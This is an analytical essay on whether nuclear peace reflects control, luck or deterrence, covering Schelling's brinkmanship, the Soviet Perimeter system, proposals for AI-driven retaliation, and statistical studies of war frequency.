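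The Thule crash shows how a safeguard can create a danger. The base had a radar to detect Soviet missiles, and the Air Force kept a bomber in the air nearby partly to check on it. If headquarters lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or a cable had failed. But the bomber carried four hydrogen bombs. If it had crashed on the base and set off a nuclear explosion, headquarters would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, just as it would in a Soviet attack. In the actual crash, the conventional explosives in all four bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion.

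A little arithmetic shows when an extra safeguard is worth having. Let r be the yearly chance of a serious accident without it, d the fraction of those accidents that it fails to stop, and c the yearly chance of a serious accident that the safeguard itself causes. When these chances are small, the new total is about r × d + c, so the safeguard helps only if

c < r × (1 − d).

Suppose r is one in 1,000 a year and the safeguard stops nine accidents out of ten. It then does more harm than good if it causes serious accidents at a rate above nine in 10,000 a year. Designers can usually estimate d, the share of accidents the safeguard stops, by testing the device. They know much less about c, the rate of accidents it causes, because that depends on interactions nobody has thought of.

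People can also undo the benefit of a safeguard. Sagan later made this case about guards at nuclear sites, and *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) takes up his argument. Several guards may share one weakness, each may relax because they expect another to notice an intruder, and managers who feel well protected may take bigger risks. In his chapter *More Will Be Worse*, Sagan supported American sharing of some safety technology with new nuclear states, but he similarly warned that a broad effort could backfire if it made those states overconfident in their own safety.

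Safeguards can still be useful. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn replies that Sagan's points call for careful thought about the number of guards but do not rule out a substantial benefit from adding more, and Sagan accepts this.

Sagan's verdict was also less one-sided than its reputation. According to Katzenstein, he found strong evidence for both theories and sided with Perrow because organisations so actively resisted learning from their mistakes. In a passage that Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan wrote that the commands had done worse than the public knew but better than anyone should reasonably have expected. He blamed the near-accidents on the limits of organisations in general and did not think the commands were incompetent.

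Normal accident theory is limited as an explanation of the past because it gives no accident rate, so its prediction of a disaster sooner or later is compatible with any number of years without one. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* suggests a way to combine the theories. On this view, good organisations resist accidents for a long time, but their staff gradually drift away from the written rules until an unlucky event catches them unprepared. If so, a long quiet period is poor evidence of safety, because it gives people time to grow careless.

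### The argument in premises

The case for luck can be set out in three steps:

1. Some dangerous episodes ended well because of things that nobody controlled.
2. If those things had gone differently, somebody would probably have used a nuclear weapon.
3. The absence of nuclear war is therefore only weak evidence that control works.

The first premise has good support, although "nobody" is too strong for some cases. No one steered the bomber past Thule, but the officer on the Wisconsin runway knew what he was doing. Much of what looks like luck from the White House was good judgement by someone lower in the chain of command. Sagan's evidence shows only that Kennedy lacked full control of American nuclear weapons in 1962, not that nobody controlled them.

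The second premise is much harder to establish, because nobody has a detailed model of how a president or a Soviet submarine captain makes decisions. Engineers at a nuclear power station do have a detailed model of their plant, and *The fair reward problem* describes how they calculate the chance that a given fault would have gone on to damage the reactor core.

Schelling had already questioned this step in 1960, arguing in an article published by Air & Space Forces Magazine that "decisions cause war", not accidents. A false alarm or a stray aircraft can prompt a decision, but someone still has to make it, so he wanted governments to constrain decisions as well as prevent accidents. This is a fair correction to accounts that go straight from a computer fault to nuclear war, but it is less reassuring when a false warning has misled the person deciding.

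Some evidence suggests that operators were hard to mislead. Katzenstein writes that those who received warnings of an attack always concluded that the system had malfunctioned, because they did not believe that a nuclear war could happen. If so, many false alarms were less dangerous than they look. But this safeguard depends on warning crews not believing that the attack they are there to detect could happen, and it might fail in a crisis, when an attack seems plausible.

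The past 81 years without nuclear use are strong evidence of good control only if a badly controlled arsenal was unlikely to get through them. Suppose someone initially thinks that good and poor control are equally likely, and that good control gives a 95 per cent chance of no nuclear use over the period. The record should raise their confidence in good control from 50 to only about 66 per cent if poor control gives a 50 per cent chance, but to 95 per cent if poor control gives a 5 per cent chance.

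The case for luck is more convincing when it rests on one or two very dangerous moments than on a long list of them. If there had been ten separate episodes, each with an even chance of nuclear war, the world would have had only about a one in a thousand chance of coming through them all. Surviving such a run would suggest that the episodes were less dangerous than they seemed, or that something besides luck prevented war, though the inference is complicated by the fact that only survivors can draw it.

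### Ignorance, safeguards and careful people

Pelopidas defines luck by the absence of effective control, so an outcome can be lucky even if historians know all its causes. When rain saves a farmer's crop, the farmer is lucky even if a meteorologist can explain the rain. Some critics would say that luck is only a name for ignorance of causes, but this definition does not depend on ignorance.

Katzenstein takes the point further by separating risk from uncertainty. Risk is a danger whose odds people know or could work out, as with dice, while under uncertainty they have no sound basis for any odds. He argues that theorists of deterrence have treated nuclear crises as risks, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev came to see that they faced uncertainty. By the end they feared an inadvertent war more than they feared each other. Katzenstein also draws on quantum physics to argue that the world itself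 is indeterminate, but the case for luck does not depend on this, because leaders could be unable to foresee or control events even in a fully determined world.

The charge of ignorance has some force against anyone who wants to give luck a percentage, because new documents can change whether an episode looks like luck or skill. So far they have often made the danger look greater, as they did for McNamara in Havana, but an archive could equally reveal a safeguard that nobody knew about.

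A better reply from defenders of deterrence is that engineers build several layers of protection because they expect some to fail. When a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, three of the four safety mechanisms in one hydrogen bomb failed, but the fourth, a switch, held. Katzenstein counts this as partial support for high reliability theory, but adds that the same type of switch failed more than 20 times over the next 20 years.

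The wider record supports the engineers too. Blair (2014), reviewing Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, cites a document that lists at least 1,200 American weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, 32 of them serious accidents. None produced a full-scale nuclear explosion. Blair gives part of the credit to safety engineers and weapons handlers, who often lacked information they needed. Many of the incidents may have been minor, but luck alone is unlikely to explain why so many incidents led to no such explosion. The argument is weaker for crises, because a president's judgement under pressure can't be tested thousands of times beforehand, as a switch can.

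Careful people can also reduce their dependence on luck. Kennedy doubted that he could control events, so he played for time and kept his options open. That gave accidents fewer chances to turn into a war, and it should count as skill. Petrov knew the warning system well enough to distrust it, but he later called his decision a 50–50 guess at best, and another officer might have been on duty that night.

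It is harder to say whether a state can count on having such people in the right place. In January 2021 General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, feared that President Trump was in serious mental decline. According to Katzenstein, he told the officers responsible for launch procedures that he had to be part of any nuclear order, although he had no legal power to stop one. Some optimists think this willingness to disobey makes deterrence safer. Katzenstein finds it unnerving, partly because deterrence theory assumes that leaders control their state's weapons. A military also cannot safely rely on disobedience, because officers who feel free to ignore a mistaken order may also ignore a sound one, including an order not to fire.

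## The view that risk itself deters, and automated retaliation as its extreme

Thomas Schelling thought the danger in nuclear forces was part of how deterrence worked, whereas people who credit luck usually treat it as something the world survived in spite of deterrence. If Schelling was right, luck and deterrence are not rival explanations for the absence of nuclear war, because leaders held back partly out of fear that they would lose control of a crisis.

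### A threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling was trying to solve a problem of credibility. An opponent knows that no sane leader would choose mutual destruction, so a threat of nuclear war is hard to believe. The problem is most severe when a state makes that threat to defend an ally. President de Gaulle of France doubted that the United States would "trade New York for Paris".

A leader can, however, take steps that might lead to nuclear war, such as putting forces on alert or sending ships to confront the other side's ships. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) calls this "the threat that leaves something to chance". He compared the two sides to mountaineers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can step closer to the edge or dance on loose gravel, and the other may give in before they both fall. Brinkmanship means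 pressing an opponent by raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. The lack of control is essential because if the leader could be sure of stopping the disaster at the last moment, the opponent would expect them to stop it.

Suppose two states quarrel over a border province, and each thinks a nuclear war would be 100 times as bad as losing the province. One of them takes steps that carry a 1 per cent risk of such a war. If the other stands firm, its expected loss from war equals the loss of the province, so yielding is just as good. At a risk of 2 per cent, yielding is better.

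The state making the threat runs the same risk as its opponent, so the contest favours whichever side cares more. If that state values the province twice as highly as its opponent does, it can tolerate a 2 per cent risk while the opponent's limit is 1 per cent. In a real crisis neither side knows the other's limit, and both may keep raising the risk because each expects the other to stop first.

The risk also accumulates over repeated crises. Over ten independent crises with a 1 per cent risk each, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. After 69 such crises it reaches 50 per cent. A tactic that looks reasonable in each crisis can therefore be a poor policy over a century. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) built a brinkmanship model of the Cuban missile crisis, and their results suggest that the crisis came very close to the brink of nuclear war.

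Schelling's theory gives a deterrent purpose to only some of the danger in the nuclear record. A risk can deter only an opponent who knows about it, and many of the near-accidents that Sagan found in American files were secret at the time, so they added to the danger without deterring anyone. Governments also worked hard to reduce risk, by installing electronic locks on weapons and setting up the hotline, which is hard to explain if they valued the risk only as a source of pressure.

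### How chance enters when leaders still choose

As Schelling himself had argued, it takes a decision to start a war. The political scientist Robert Powell saw this as a serious weakness in Schelling's theory. He argued in 1985 that if leaders remain in control and ordering a nuclear war is irrational, "there is nothing to be left to chance".

Pauly and McDermott took up this objection in a 2023 article on the psychology of brinkmanship. They argue that chance and choice can exist together, because nobody can predict what a frightened or humiliated leader will choose. They describe three ways in which a crisis can get out of hand:

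- **Accidents:** Forces on alert near an enemy are more likely to collide or to shoot down the wrong aircraft. The leaders on both sides then have to decide how to respond.
- **Loss of self-control:** A leader may order an attack out of panic or a wish for revenge, or may act on a false alarm.
- **Loss of control over others:** Officers who already have authority to fire may use it, or an opponent in a limited war may decide to widen it.

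Schelling's cliff had a curved slope on which a climber might slip all the way down. Pauly and McDermott think a cliff with ledges is a better picture, because a climber who falls usually lands on a ledge, perhaps injured, and can still choose whether to climb back up. They want to explain why one leader climbs back and another jumps. Part of their answer is that people badly want revenge after an attack, even though a cost-benefit calculation gives it no value. That makes retaliation more believable than Powell's argument implies.

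Leaders cannot necessarily make themselves seem irrational at will. In 1969 President Nixon tried to frighten North Vietnam and the Soviet Union into concessions by seeming unstable, a tactic he called the "madman theory". He sent eighteen bombers with thermonuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace and told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, to inform the Soviet ambassador that the president was out of control. A senior North Vietnamese diplomat later explained that his government had seen through the act because American troops were steadily leaving Vietnam. The alert gained nothing and created a real risk of an accident, as two of the bombers flew so close together that a classified report later called it unsafe.

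Other scholars doubt that the theory is worth repairing. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), a roundtable on the article, opens with the historian Marc Trachtenberg's work on July 1914, a standard example of leaders losing control. Trachtenberg concluded that they had kept control and that the German chancellor chose to stop trying to prevent a war, though other historians dispute this reading. In the same roundtable, Joshua Rovner suggests that threats of this kind may neither win concessions nor cause escalation. Janice Gross Stein points to the war in Ukraine, where the United States did not give in to Russian nuclear threats and warned of a severe conventional response rather than a nuclear one.

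Pauly and McDermott replied that the net effect of such threats was still unclear, and that luck may have played a bigger part than people like to admit. Their theory explains how a risk can exist, but we cannot estimate its size from their historical cases, which are only illustrations. If they are right, the 1 per cent in the example above is partly a guess about how well another person will control their temper.

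### What the nuclear peace may cost

Schelling also thought that one effect of a limited war, and sometimes its purpose, was to raise the risk of a larger one. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) builds a formal model on this idea. A defender holds something that a challenger wants, but neither values it enough to launch a nuclear strike deliberately. The defender chooses the size of its conventional forces, which sets p, its chance of winning a conventional war. The challenger then decides whether to make a move, and if it does, the defender decides whether to fight or give way.

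A war in the model ends either conventionally or in an unintended nuclear exchange. Wars turn nuclear at a rate n, say per month, and end conventionally at a rate α / (p × (1 − p)), where α is a constant. The second rate is lowest when p is 50 per cent, so wars between equals last longest and leave the most time for an unintended nuclear exchange.

For deterrence to hold, the challenger must expect to lose more than it gains from a war, and it must also believe that the defender would fight. Let v be the value of the prize, c the monthly cost of conventional war and N the loss in a nuclear exchange, and assume for simplicity that these are the same for both sides. The challenger holds back if

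p ≥ αv / (c + nN),

and the defender is willing to fight if

p ≥ 1 − αv / (c + nN).

More nuclear risk lowers the challenger's threshold and raises the defender's. The table shows this effect with invented numbers, where the loss from a nuclear exchange is again 100 times the value of the prize (v = 1, N = 100, α = 0.25 and c = 0.4).

| Monthly nuclear risk, n | Challenger holds back from p = | Defender will fight from p = | Needed for deterrence |
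|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 42% | 58% | 58% |

A little nuclear risk lets this defender deter the challenger with weaker forces. More risk makes the defender reluctant to fight, so it has to strengthen its forces again before the challenger will believe it would fight.

Schram finds that nuclear risk makes war less frequent overall, which supports the idea of a nuclear peace. But some of that peace comes from defenders giving way because war has become too dangerous. Nuclear risk tends to make deterrence cheaper when both sides value the prize highly, as the superpowers did West Germany. If both care about it less, as in many Cold War disputes outside Europe, the defender may need larger conventional forces than it would in a world without nuclear weapons, which leaves the people who pay for them worse off even if no war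 comes.

Schram presents this as a partial explanation of why NATO and the Warsaw Pact spent so much on conventional forces. It fits Europe awkwardly, because the model implies that nuclear weapons saved money there, but spending might have been even higher without them.

The model also implies that wars between nuclear states should be shorter and more decisive, because longer wars are more dangerous. Schram applies this to Hungary in 1956, where the Soviet Union sent in 30,000 troops and crushed the revolution in eight days, before the West could become involved. The case fits the model, but a government facing a revolt has other reasons to end it quickly. The result also depends on the assumption that a sudden, heavy attack is not itself more likely to set off a nuclear response, which Schram leaves for later research. The model does not cover the Cuban missile crisis, in which the nuclear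 risk arose without a conventional war.

### Perimeter and the removal of choice

Schram lists automated launch decisions among the things that raise n. A state might accept that extra risk to make its threats more believable. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains the attraction with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Alerts, public threats and delegation to officers all leave a person who might decide against launching, whereas a computer would carry out its program even if the result was national suicide.

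Automated retaliation takes brinkmanship to an extreme. It leaves less doubt that the state would retaliate after an attack, but more reason to worry that the machine will respond to an attack that has not happened.

The Soviet Union built the nearest thing to such a machine during the Cold War, a semi-automatic system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. In Schwartz and Horowitz's account it worked like this:

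1. Somebody switched the system on.
2. A network of sensors watched for the radiation, ground shocks and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership.
4. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were too, and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.
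5. The officer could then order retaliation.

Perimeter therefore left people at both ends of the process and did not fire by itself. A false radar warning would not have been enough to set it off, because it required an explosion. An accidental explosion that also cut communications might have been enough, and a crash on the Thule base could have caused the same confusion. It is hard to know how much of a safeguard the last officer was, because someone in a bunker who hears that a bomb has gone off and that contact with Moscow has been lost has little to check the machine against.

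Little is publicly known about the system. Schwartz and Horowitz write that it may still be active in some form. An earlier version of their paper, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), cites a single article from 2009 for its description of the system.

Perimeter also differed from the steering-wheel trick in its purpose. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls it fundamentally defensive, because it was meant to guarantee retaliation if an American first strike killed the leadership. Such a system might even calm a crisis, because leaders who are sure that their deaths will not prevent retaliation have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. It could do this in complete secrecy, whereas a machine meant to frighten an opponent is useless unless the opponent knows about it.

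### The proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the United States may need an automated retaliation system of its own. They worried that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones could leave a president too few minutes to respond, and that a first strike might destroy the command system before anyone gave an order. Schwartz and Horowitz quote their proposal for "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

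The worry is reasonable, since surviving submarines might wait for an order that nobody was left to send. An automated system could retaliate without that order, so an enemy who knew about it would not expect to prevent retaliation by killing the president.

Most replies concern mistakes. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre, also writing in War on the Rocks, point out that Petrov recognised the false alarm of 1983 because he understood its context, and that machines often lack this understanding. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that there is no data from nuclear wars to train such a system on, and that an opponent might manipulate the information it receives. Even Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who think AI could make nuclear forces more stable, insist that accountable humans must make any decision to use the weapons.

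Hacking is a further problem. In a series of war games that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in the other side's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. The logic of deterrence would predict this if the players thought they had disabled the other side's retaliation.

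How much these replies matter depends on what triggers the system. The Petrov case is a strong argument against a machine that launches on warning, but a weaker one against a machine that waits for nuclear explosions on its country's soil. However, Lowther and McGiffin's concern about shrinking decision times favours launching on warning, which is faster and more dangerous.

The benefit is also small for a state that can already retaliate. If an attacker thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of retaliation, a dead hand can add at most ten percentage points to a risk already far too high to accept, but any chance of a mistaken launch is a new danger. The case for a dead hand is stronger for a state whose leaders and communications an enemy could destroy in one strike. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion among specialists, makes a similar distinction, arguing that Russia needs an automated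 chain of command and the United States does not.

### Would an automated threat work?

Schwartz and Horowitz used an aggressive threat to test whether automation makes nuclear threats more effective. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia.

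The participants then read one of two versions. In one, Putin would make the final decision to launch nuclear weapons. In the other, Russia's AI systems would launch them automatically if its early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. This version also said that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. Such a system is far more dangerous than Perimeter, since it would respond to a conventional attack with a nuclear one and has no officer in a bunker to decide whether to launch.

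The researchers ran the experiment on two samples of the British public and one of Members of Parliament. For the second public sample and the MPs, they removed the statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, because it might have exaggerated the effect. Because there were so few MPs, each read both versions, in random order. The table shows the effect of the automated threat compared with the threat Putin controlled.

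| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Expected chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO acts | 12 points higher | higher | no clear difference (about 39% for both) |
| Support for NATO acting anyway | lower | no clear difference | about 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | higher | no clear difference |

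In the 2023 sample, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the non-automated threat. But neither threat came close to eliminating support for military action, which remained between 42 and 47 per cent.

The results for the two groups are hard to reconcile. The public consistently found the automated threat more credible but was only sometimes more willing to yield, while the MPs yielded more even though they did not find it more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. They also suggest that an unprecedented machine would give MPs a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results, and the finding about MPs comes from only 117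 people.

The public's fear of accidents might discourage a government from building an automated retaliation system. It might also add to the pressure on the target, since in Schelling's theory the chance of an accident is part of the threat.

Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automated threats to backfire by making the British public more hostile to Russia, more supportive of military spending and less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons. Automated threats made no significant difference to any of these when compared with explicit threats under Putin's control. The 2025 version also reports reactions to a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, both kinds of explicit nuclear threat had all three effects.

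These are survey answers, and a cabinet in a real crisis might behave differently. The scenario also told participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on, which removed the doubt that would probably matter most. A real government would have to persuade its opponent that the system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that it could stage a test or make a public announcement, but the opponent might still suspect that somebody in Moscow had kept a way to turn the system off.

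## Have nuclear weapons made war rarer?

Deterrence theorists, those who credit luck and followers of Schelling all assume that nuclear weapons greatly affected whether the great powers fought. The political scientist John Mueller thinks the great powers would have stayed at peace without nuclear weapons.

### Would the peace have come anyway?

In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), Mueller gave four reasons why the superpowers would have avoided a third world war even if nobody had built the bomb. Their leaders remembered the Second World War, which had killed about 50 million people. Both countries had come out of it dominant in their own regions, so neither had a grievance worth another such war. Soviet doctrine called for revolution and subversion rather than open invasion. And both governments believed a small war could easily grow into a large one.

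Mueller thought a long conventional war was frightening enough to deter Stalin. Even if Soviet troops had overrun Western Europe, they could not have stopped the United States from mobilising across the Atlantic and counterattacking, as it had after 1941. Stalin knew what the American economy could do, because it had supplied the Soviet Union with more than 400,000 trucks and 16 million pairs of boots. Mueller compared nuclear and conventional world wars to jumps from the 50th and 5th floors, since the higher jump is more terrifying but hardly anyone who is even slightly content with life would try either.

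Memory alone cannot have kept the peace, because the First World War was also horrific and the Second World War began 21 years after it ended. Mueller replied that most countries did learn from the first war, but a few wanted territory badly enough to risk another. His argument therefore depends mainly on the superpowers being satisfied with what they had. He accepted that nuclear weapons might help restrain a reckless leader like Hitler, but thought the superpowers had never come close to needing that protection.

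Robert Jervis, the theorist of the nuclear revolution, replied in the same issue of the journal *International Security* with *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*. He pointed out that most people in the defeated countries survived the Second World War and many later prospered. The Soviet Union gained so much power from its victory that its leaders may have thought the war worth its losses. A nuclear war would ruin both sides, possibly within hours, before anyone had time to negotiate. Without nuclear weapons, Jervis added, states would keep looking for ways to win quickly and with few losses, as Germany did in 1940 and Israel in 1967.

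Mueller's own history supports Jervis on quick wars. He writes that the governments that started both world wars thought they could avoid a long war of attrition. If leaders made that mistake twice, fear of a long conventional war is a less reliable deterrent than fear of a nuclear one. But this does not prove that the superpowers would have fought without nuclear weapons, since they may have had nothing worth fighting over. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order* concludes that nobody can prove or disprove Mueller's assumption.

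Mueller (2020) describes two other explanations for the long peace, both of which give much of the credit to the United States. In one, American military power kept order, perhaps with some help from the fear of nuclear weapons. In the other, the United States built international institutions, promoted economic development and helped spread democracy. All of this began within a few years of Hiroshima, so the timing of the long peace does little to distinguish these explanations from one that credits the bomb.

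### The failures that scholars overlook

Ward Wilson, a historian and critic of nuclear weapons, argued in the blog post *Ward Wilson Wednesdays* (2013) that the case for nuclear deterrence rests on selective evidence, because scholars repeatedly cite its successes and largely ignore its failures.

Part 4 of the series gives the Berlin blockade as an example. In July 1948 the United States moved B-29 bombers, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, to England. These particular aircraft could not carry nuclear weapons, but everyone took the move as a nuclear threat. The Soviet Union kept up the blockade until May 1949. John Lewis Gaddis counts the threat as a success because the crisis got no worse. Wilson calls this moving the goalposts.

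Before the 1991 Gulf War, the United States threatened Iraq with the strongest possible response if it used chemical or biological weapons, set fire to oil wells or carried out terrorist attacks on American allies. Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons, and a former commander of American nuclear forces has cited this as proof that deterrence works. But Iraq did burn the wells and fire missiles at Israeli civilians.

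These cases are good evidence that vague nuclear threats often fail to get a government what it wants. They are weaker evidence about the long peace, because neither led to a war between great powers. Wilson accepts that nuclear deterrence probably works some of the time, but objects that it has to work every time.

### A break with the past or a lull?

Wars vary enormously in size. In the mid-twentieth century Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, proposed that their death tolls follow a power law, in which the chance that a war kills at least x people is proportional to

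x^−(α − 1).

Richardson also proposed that new wars break out at random, at a constant average rate. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested both ideas in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) and explained the work further in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). He found that both were consistent with data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

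Clauset estimated a power-law exponent (α) of 1.53 for wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, so wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare. Very large wars are therefore uncommon but not anomalous, and one century may have two while the next has none. Clauset's model gives a 43 per cent chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War in any hundred years. At that rate, the chance of going 81 years without one is roughly 60 per cent.

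He then looked at large wars, which he defined as the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

| Period | Large wars | One every |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Clauset tested whether chance could explain the quiet years after 1940. He kept the dates of all 95 wars and simulated history many times, each time giving every war a death toll drawn at random from the real list. About 62 per cent of the simulated histories contained a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars. He concluded that the post-war pattern would have to last about another hundred years before statisticians could distinguish it from a random lull.

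The 62 per cent is the chance that such a quiet stretch occurs somewhere in the record. Believers in deterrence expect one specifically after 1945, which is less likely to happen by chance. If large wars had continued at the 1823–1939 rate, there would have been about ten between 1940 and 2003. A random process with that average produces five or fewer only about 5 per cent of the time, or about 10 per cent after allowing for uncertainty in the earlier rate. However, a count that starts just after the worst war on record is likely to show an improvement, so these percentages overstate the case for a real change.

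The political scientist Bear Braumoeller also doubted that war is in decline. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he found that the rate at which states start conflicts rose for nearly two centuries and dropped only after the Cold War. That drop came more than 40 years after Hiroshima, so it is hard to credit to the bomb alone. He also fitted power laws to the wars before and after 1945 and could not reject the hypothesis that both periods followed the same one. *Trends in International Warfare*, a summary by his research group, concludes that extremely lethal wars are no less likely now than in the 1930s, and that the international order strongly influences how often states start conflicts.

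Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, reached a different conclusion from much the same data, 95 wars from 1816 to 2007. They looked for the year when a change in the distribution of battle deaths would best fit the record, and found 1950, the year the Korean War began. After that, wars tended to kill fewer people. Hjort told the University of Oslo's magazine Apollon that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

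Clauset's test for the long peace counts only the 24 largest wars, while Cunen and colleagues model the whole range of war sizes. Their method uses more data, but a fall in the size of medium wars is weak evidence about the huge ones that nuclear weapons are supposed to prevent. Clauset also assumes that nothing changed unless the data rule this out, which is a demanding standard with so few large wars. The rate of large wars halved after 1940, but his test cannot distinguish that fall from chance. He accepts that a moderate change may have happened and rules out only a dramatic one.

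Other teams have found different dates. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) reports that an earlier analysis by Hjort pointed to 1965. According to the University of York, its mathematicians later found one change in the 1830s and another in the past 30 years. One of the researchers suggests the more recent change may be due to peacekeeping and closer cooperation between countries. Competent researchers have arrived at 1950, 1965 and the 1990s from similar records, so the date is too uncertain to identify a cause.

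### Do pairs of nuclear states fight less?

A more direct test compares pairs of states. Researchers list every pair for every year, record whether the two fought, and use regression to estimate whether nuclear weapons changed the odds. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found that war was much less likely when both states had nuclear weapons, but that disputes and wars were more likely when only one did.

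According to Bell and Miller's *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), earlier work implied that pairs of nuclear states were 2.7 million times less likely to go to war than other pairs. Using methods they considered more appropriate, Bell and Miller found no significant difference between the two groups. Bell and Miller (2013) had already attributed the 2.7 million figure to a computational error.

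Estimates in the millions are a known problem when a group has no recorded wars. Suppose that 1,000 records of nuclear pairs contain no wars and 1,000 records of other pairs contain ten. An ordinary logistic regression fits the first group best by setting its odds of war to zero, so the estimated protection grows without limit until the software stops. Statistical methods for rare events avoid this, but they cannot make up for the lack of data on wars between nuclear pairs.

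Bell and Miller also accounted for how much each pair of states had fought before both had the bomb. Bitter rivals are more likely to want nuclear weapons, so a model that leaves out their history may attribute to the bomb conflict that stems from an older rivalry. With this correction, pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons were no more prone to small clashes than other pairs. When only one side had them, Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, though not more war. They suggest that states with new nuclear weapons widen their ambitions and quarrel with countries they had not fought before.

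*Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023), a later reanalysis, disputes this last finding, arguing that it depends heavily on including every possible pair of states and treating them as comparable. When differences between pairs were handled in other ways, the emboldening effect was much weaker, but a deterrent effect remained.

There is little evidence on whether nuclear weapons have made war rarer. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) counts 44 pairs of nuclear states between 1954 and 2010, which fought one war, at Kargil, in a total of 1,115 pair-years. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their true rate of war runs from one in 200 pair-years to one in 44,000. Non-nuclear pairs fought roughly one war per 27,000 pair-years, which falls inside that range. The two groups are also hard to compare, because most non-nuclear pairs, such as Tanzania and Turkey, had no reason to fight,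 and many nuclear pairs, such as Britain and France, are allies.

So Bell and Miller were right to reject the factor of 2.7 million, but their finding does not show that nuclear weapons have no effect. A strong effect on the few rivals that might really go to war could easily fail to show up in a comparison like this.

### The stability-instability paradox

Rauchhaus thought his results supported the stability-instability paradox, Glenn Snyder's idea that a stable nuclear balance makes smaller fights more likely. Suppose a state can seize a mountain ridge but would lose 1,000 times the ridge's value in a nuclear war. Leaving aside losses from the fighting itself, the attack is worthwhile only if the chance of escalation is below about one in 1,000. A stable nuclear balance might cut that chance to one in 10,000, which would make the attack attractive. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*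 (Trager 2024) makes the same connection with a formal model, in which giving one side a reason to strike first with nuclear weapons sharply reduces the chance of conventional war.

It is harder to say which states the paradox should apply to, but a 2015 model by Robert Powell, the critic of Schelling's theory, suggests an answer. A state that uses more conventional force in a crisis is more likely to win the fighting, but it also raises the risk of nuclear war. The stronger side may therefore hold back some of its strength, which a weaker state can exploit if it cares more about the dispute. Powell thought this described Pakistan's position over Kashmir. By a standard index, Pakistan has less than 20 per cent of India's capabilities.

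Bailo and Goldsmith tested the paradox on three pairs of rivals. For each pair they built an artificial twin, a weighted mixture of other pairs whose combined record of conflict was similar to the real pair's before the second state got the bomb, and then compared the two in later years. India and Pakistan clashed more than their twin did after 1990, when the study counts Pakistan as a nuclear state. China and India did not clash more than their twin, which agrees with Powell's model because neither cared strongly about their border dispute. North Korea and the United States did not either, although Powell's model implies that they should have. The data end in 2010, so the North Korean result covers only four years.

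The paradox therefore describes India and Pakistan fairly well, but there is little evidence for it as a general law. It is also nearly impossible to disprove when people apply it loosely, because both calm and small wars can count as successes for deterrence.

### What deterrence theorists and sceptics would have predicted

Case studies can show what leaders were thinking, which the statistics cannot. But they are useful only if each side of the debate says in advance what it expects to find.

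| Case | A deterrence theorist would expect | A sceptic would expect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-nuclear states against nuclear ones | No attacks on vital interests | Attacks despite the nuclear risk | 16 wars from 1945 to 2010 |
| Kargil, 1999 | No war, or a small one | War, with conventional and diplomatic limits | A war with about 1,000 deaths |
| Ukraine since 2022 | No direct war between Russia and NATO | Nuclear threats fail to stop Ukraine or its suppliers | Both predictions held |
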